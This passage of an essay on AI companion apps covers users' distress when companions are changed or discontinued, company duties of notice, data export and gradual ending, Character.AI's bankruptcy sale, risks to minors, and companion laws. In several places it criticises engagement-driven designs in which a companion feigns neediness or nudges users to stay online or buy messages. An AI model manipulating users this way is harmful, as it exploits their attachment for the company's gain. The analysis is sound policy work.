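Do and colleagues used programs to detect signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written around the time of 19 of these events. They compared the days after each event with the trend over the previous 90 days, and used three unrelated forums to account for wider changes in mood. After a typical event, the odds of a post showing anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds of it showing suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had shown suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards.

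The estimate for suicidal thoughts is so uncertain that there may have been no increase. Upset users may also have posted more while contented ones stayed quiet, which would raise the rate even if nobody felt worse. And the researchers mostly included only events that users had complained about, so milder changes are missing.

Comparing the events still suggests that the way a company makes a change affects how badly people take it. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 46% more when a change took away something that sustained the relationship than when it didn't. The odds of lonely language rose by about 49% more when the company offered no practical help than when it did. Both figures could be far off, because they come from only 19 events.

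Grief after such a change isn't a sign of illness. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress may be an expected response when a support service suddenly disappears, and that we could also see it as a consumer protection issue. That seems right for most users. We don't usually diagnose people who are upset about losing a friend, and we expect a business to plan for distress it is about to cause.

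### Notice, copies and a gradual ending

A company can have duties to a companion's users even if it never promised to keep the companion running. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a principle that applies here. Suppose you have deliberately or carelessly led someone to expect something of you, and you have good reason to think they will suffer a significant loss if you don't do it. Then you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss, such as doing what they expected, warning them in time, or compensating them.

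A company that advertises a companion who cares has led people to expect that the companion will still be there next month. A company that sells a general assistant has created that expectation less deliberately, but once it knows that many users are attached, it can't claim to be surprised that they rely on it. The principle supports several duties more modest than running a companion forever, which it doesn't require of anyone.

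**Notice** is the most basic duty. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people who were warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who weren't, especially if they were more attached. Notice also has a downside, since participants in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues grew sadder in the last week, when they knew that the AI was about to go. But people can use the time to say goodbye, save what they want and tell a friend. The companion app Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before it shut down. A tenant usually gets at least a month, and that seems a reasonable minimum for someone losing a partner of two years. Makers should be allowed to give less notice in emergencies, such as when a model is encouraging self-harm.

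Users should also be able to **export their history**, including their chats and the companion's written persona and saved notes. Many Soulmate users tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. An export won't fully preserve a companion, because the company keeps the model behind it, but it costs little to provide. When Inflection turned to business customers, it gave users of its chatbot Pi a way to export their conversations.

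A **gradual ending** means keeping the old version available for some months, or at least letting people finish their conversations. This is harder once a company has run out of money, so companies have to prepare earlier. Embodied, which made Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round collapsed. It released software called OpenMoxie so that the robots could keep their basic functions. Regulators could require companies to prepare something similar in advance, or to keep enough money in reserve to run the service for two more months.

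Regulators should also consider endings. Half of the 30 disruptions happened at least partly for safety or compliance reasons, including pressure from app stores and rights holders. A rule that protects future users can hurt current ones if companies must comply immediately.

A company also has duties while the relationship continues, because it can often see that a user is becoming dependent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest mild responses, such as asking users what they think before giving advice, encouraging them to consider other support, or reminding them that a companion can change. They point out that a false alarm does harm if it interrupts a relationship that is helping someone. A company should need more evidence for more intrusive responses, and it shouldn't cut anyone off based on an automatic detector alone.

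### Who gets the conversations

Detecting dependence requires reading users' most private conversations. The same data would be very useful for keeping them online, so a company that collects it for safety shouldn't use it to increase engagement. The chats also contain secrets about spouses, parents and friends who never agreed to have them read.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how hard it can be to protect both the relationship and the data. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on October 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

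*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, named the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a little-known company that had bid over $32 million for the platform. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was due on December 7 and 8.

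Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories would pass to the buyer so that people could continue without interruption, while the accounts and data of under-18s would not be transferred. The company denied reports that it was selling user data to a data buyer. For an attached user, the transfer is much better than a shutdown, but it also gives years of confessions to a business the user never chose and may know nothing about.

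When a companion platform is sold, the fairest solution is to let each user decide what happens to their history. Before the sale closes, the seller should tell users who the buyer is and give them time to move with the platform, take a copy and leave, or delete everything. Users who don't answer are a harder case, because deleting their histories could destroy something they love, and giving them to the buyer assumes consent they never gave. The seller could lock those histories until the user next logs in and chooses. The buyer should also have to keep the seller's privacy promises, since users spoke freely because of them.

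Users were lucky to keep their companions. The auction was meant to get the most value for the company's stakeholders, and the winning bidder happened to want to run the platform. If nobody had wanted to run it, users would have had no obvious right to stop it from closing.

### Why minors are different

One reason to treat minors differently is that the autonomy argument covers only adults. Another is that each of the four concerns is stronger for minors. A fourteen-year-old is less experienced at recognising a manipulative partner, and De Freitas notes that adolescents' social sensitivity develops ahead of their impulse control. Teenagers are still making the friends and learning the habits that an adult falls back on. They also have less say when a parent or company takes the companion away.

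Several families have sued over the deaths of teenagers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III alleged that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from offline activities and saw the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) mentions several suits by families who say their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his use of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app.

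These are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause. In May 2025, the judge in the Garcia case allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims that treat the app as a defective product. The case later settled, so no court will decide in it whether the chatbot contributed to his death. But even without proof of causation, a company can know that it is unreasonable to offer a child an artificial romantic partner that is always available and may respond badly in a crisis.

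The case for denying minors all access to companions is less clear. In the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, 18% used companions to practise social interactions. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s distressed some of the people it was meant to protect. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have restricted minors' access, arguing that the state couldn't prepare young people for AI by keeping them from it.

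A reasonable middle position would forbid romance, sexual content and pretended neediness for minors, but allow a tutor or a character in a story. It would also require companies to offer some support as they phase out existing relationships. Its main drawback is that adults may have to prove their age to use a companion at all, and so hand over still more personal data.

### What companion laws require

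Laws on companions mostly deal with disclosure and crises. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, and New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, are the most specific of the ones below. The EU's AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act apply to companions only as part of something broader. As first enacted, they compare as follows:

| Law | Main requirements that bear on companions | Engagement targets or wellbeing scores |
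|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Disclose the AI if a reasonable person could be misled; have a suicide-prevention protocol; for known minors, limit sexual content and send a reminder every three hours | No rule on either, though operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts |
| New York, companion law | Have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm; remind users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human | No rule on either |
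| EU, AI Act | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious; no manipulation that causes significant harm | No specific rule, though the ban on manipulation might cover some engagement designs |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Deal with illegal content and protect children, on services where users share content or search | No rule on either |

None of these laws limits what a company may tune a companion for. California came closest with an early version of SB 243, which would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that section before the bill passed. Among the rules in force elsewhere, China's ban on designs that induce emotional dependence goes furthest.

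The Bennett School post argues that companions escape the EU AI Act's rules because the sections on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, such as faces and voices, and not what people type. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation is more promising, and the Act also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. But a regulator would have to show that a companion distorted someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. A message that keeps a user online for another minute and a half probably wouldn't qualify, even if it came every night.

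Britain's Online Safety Act covers AI-generated content that users share with each other, but a companion that only chats privately with one person can fall outside it.

Ordinary consumer law may sometimes do more. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group, which owns dating apps, sold subscriptions by sending notifications that hinted someone liked the user, and became subject to a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission. A companion that invents a need in order to sell a message pack does something similar. Data protection law also helps in Europe, where people can already demand a copy of much of the personal data they have given a company.

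Disclosure does little for most dependent users, who know that they are talking to an AI. The three-hour reminder won't reach many of them either, since even the social users in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged under an hour a day. A rule that companions must accept a clear goodbye would be more useful, and it would be easy to test because De Freitas and colleagues have already shown how. Legislators could also make companies disclose which measures they use to choose between versions of a companion. Users and researchers could then find out which companies have engagement targets, though the targets would still be allowed.

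The law is changing quickly. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, reviews a year of new state laws, proposals in Congress and two Virginia chatbot bills. Such bills could easily include the duties of notice, export and gradual ending, and companies would find these much easier to follow than a general ban on dependence.
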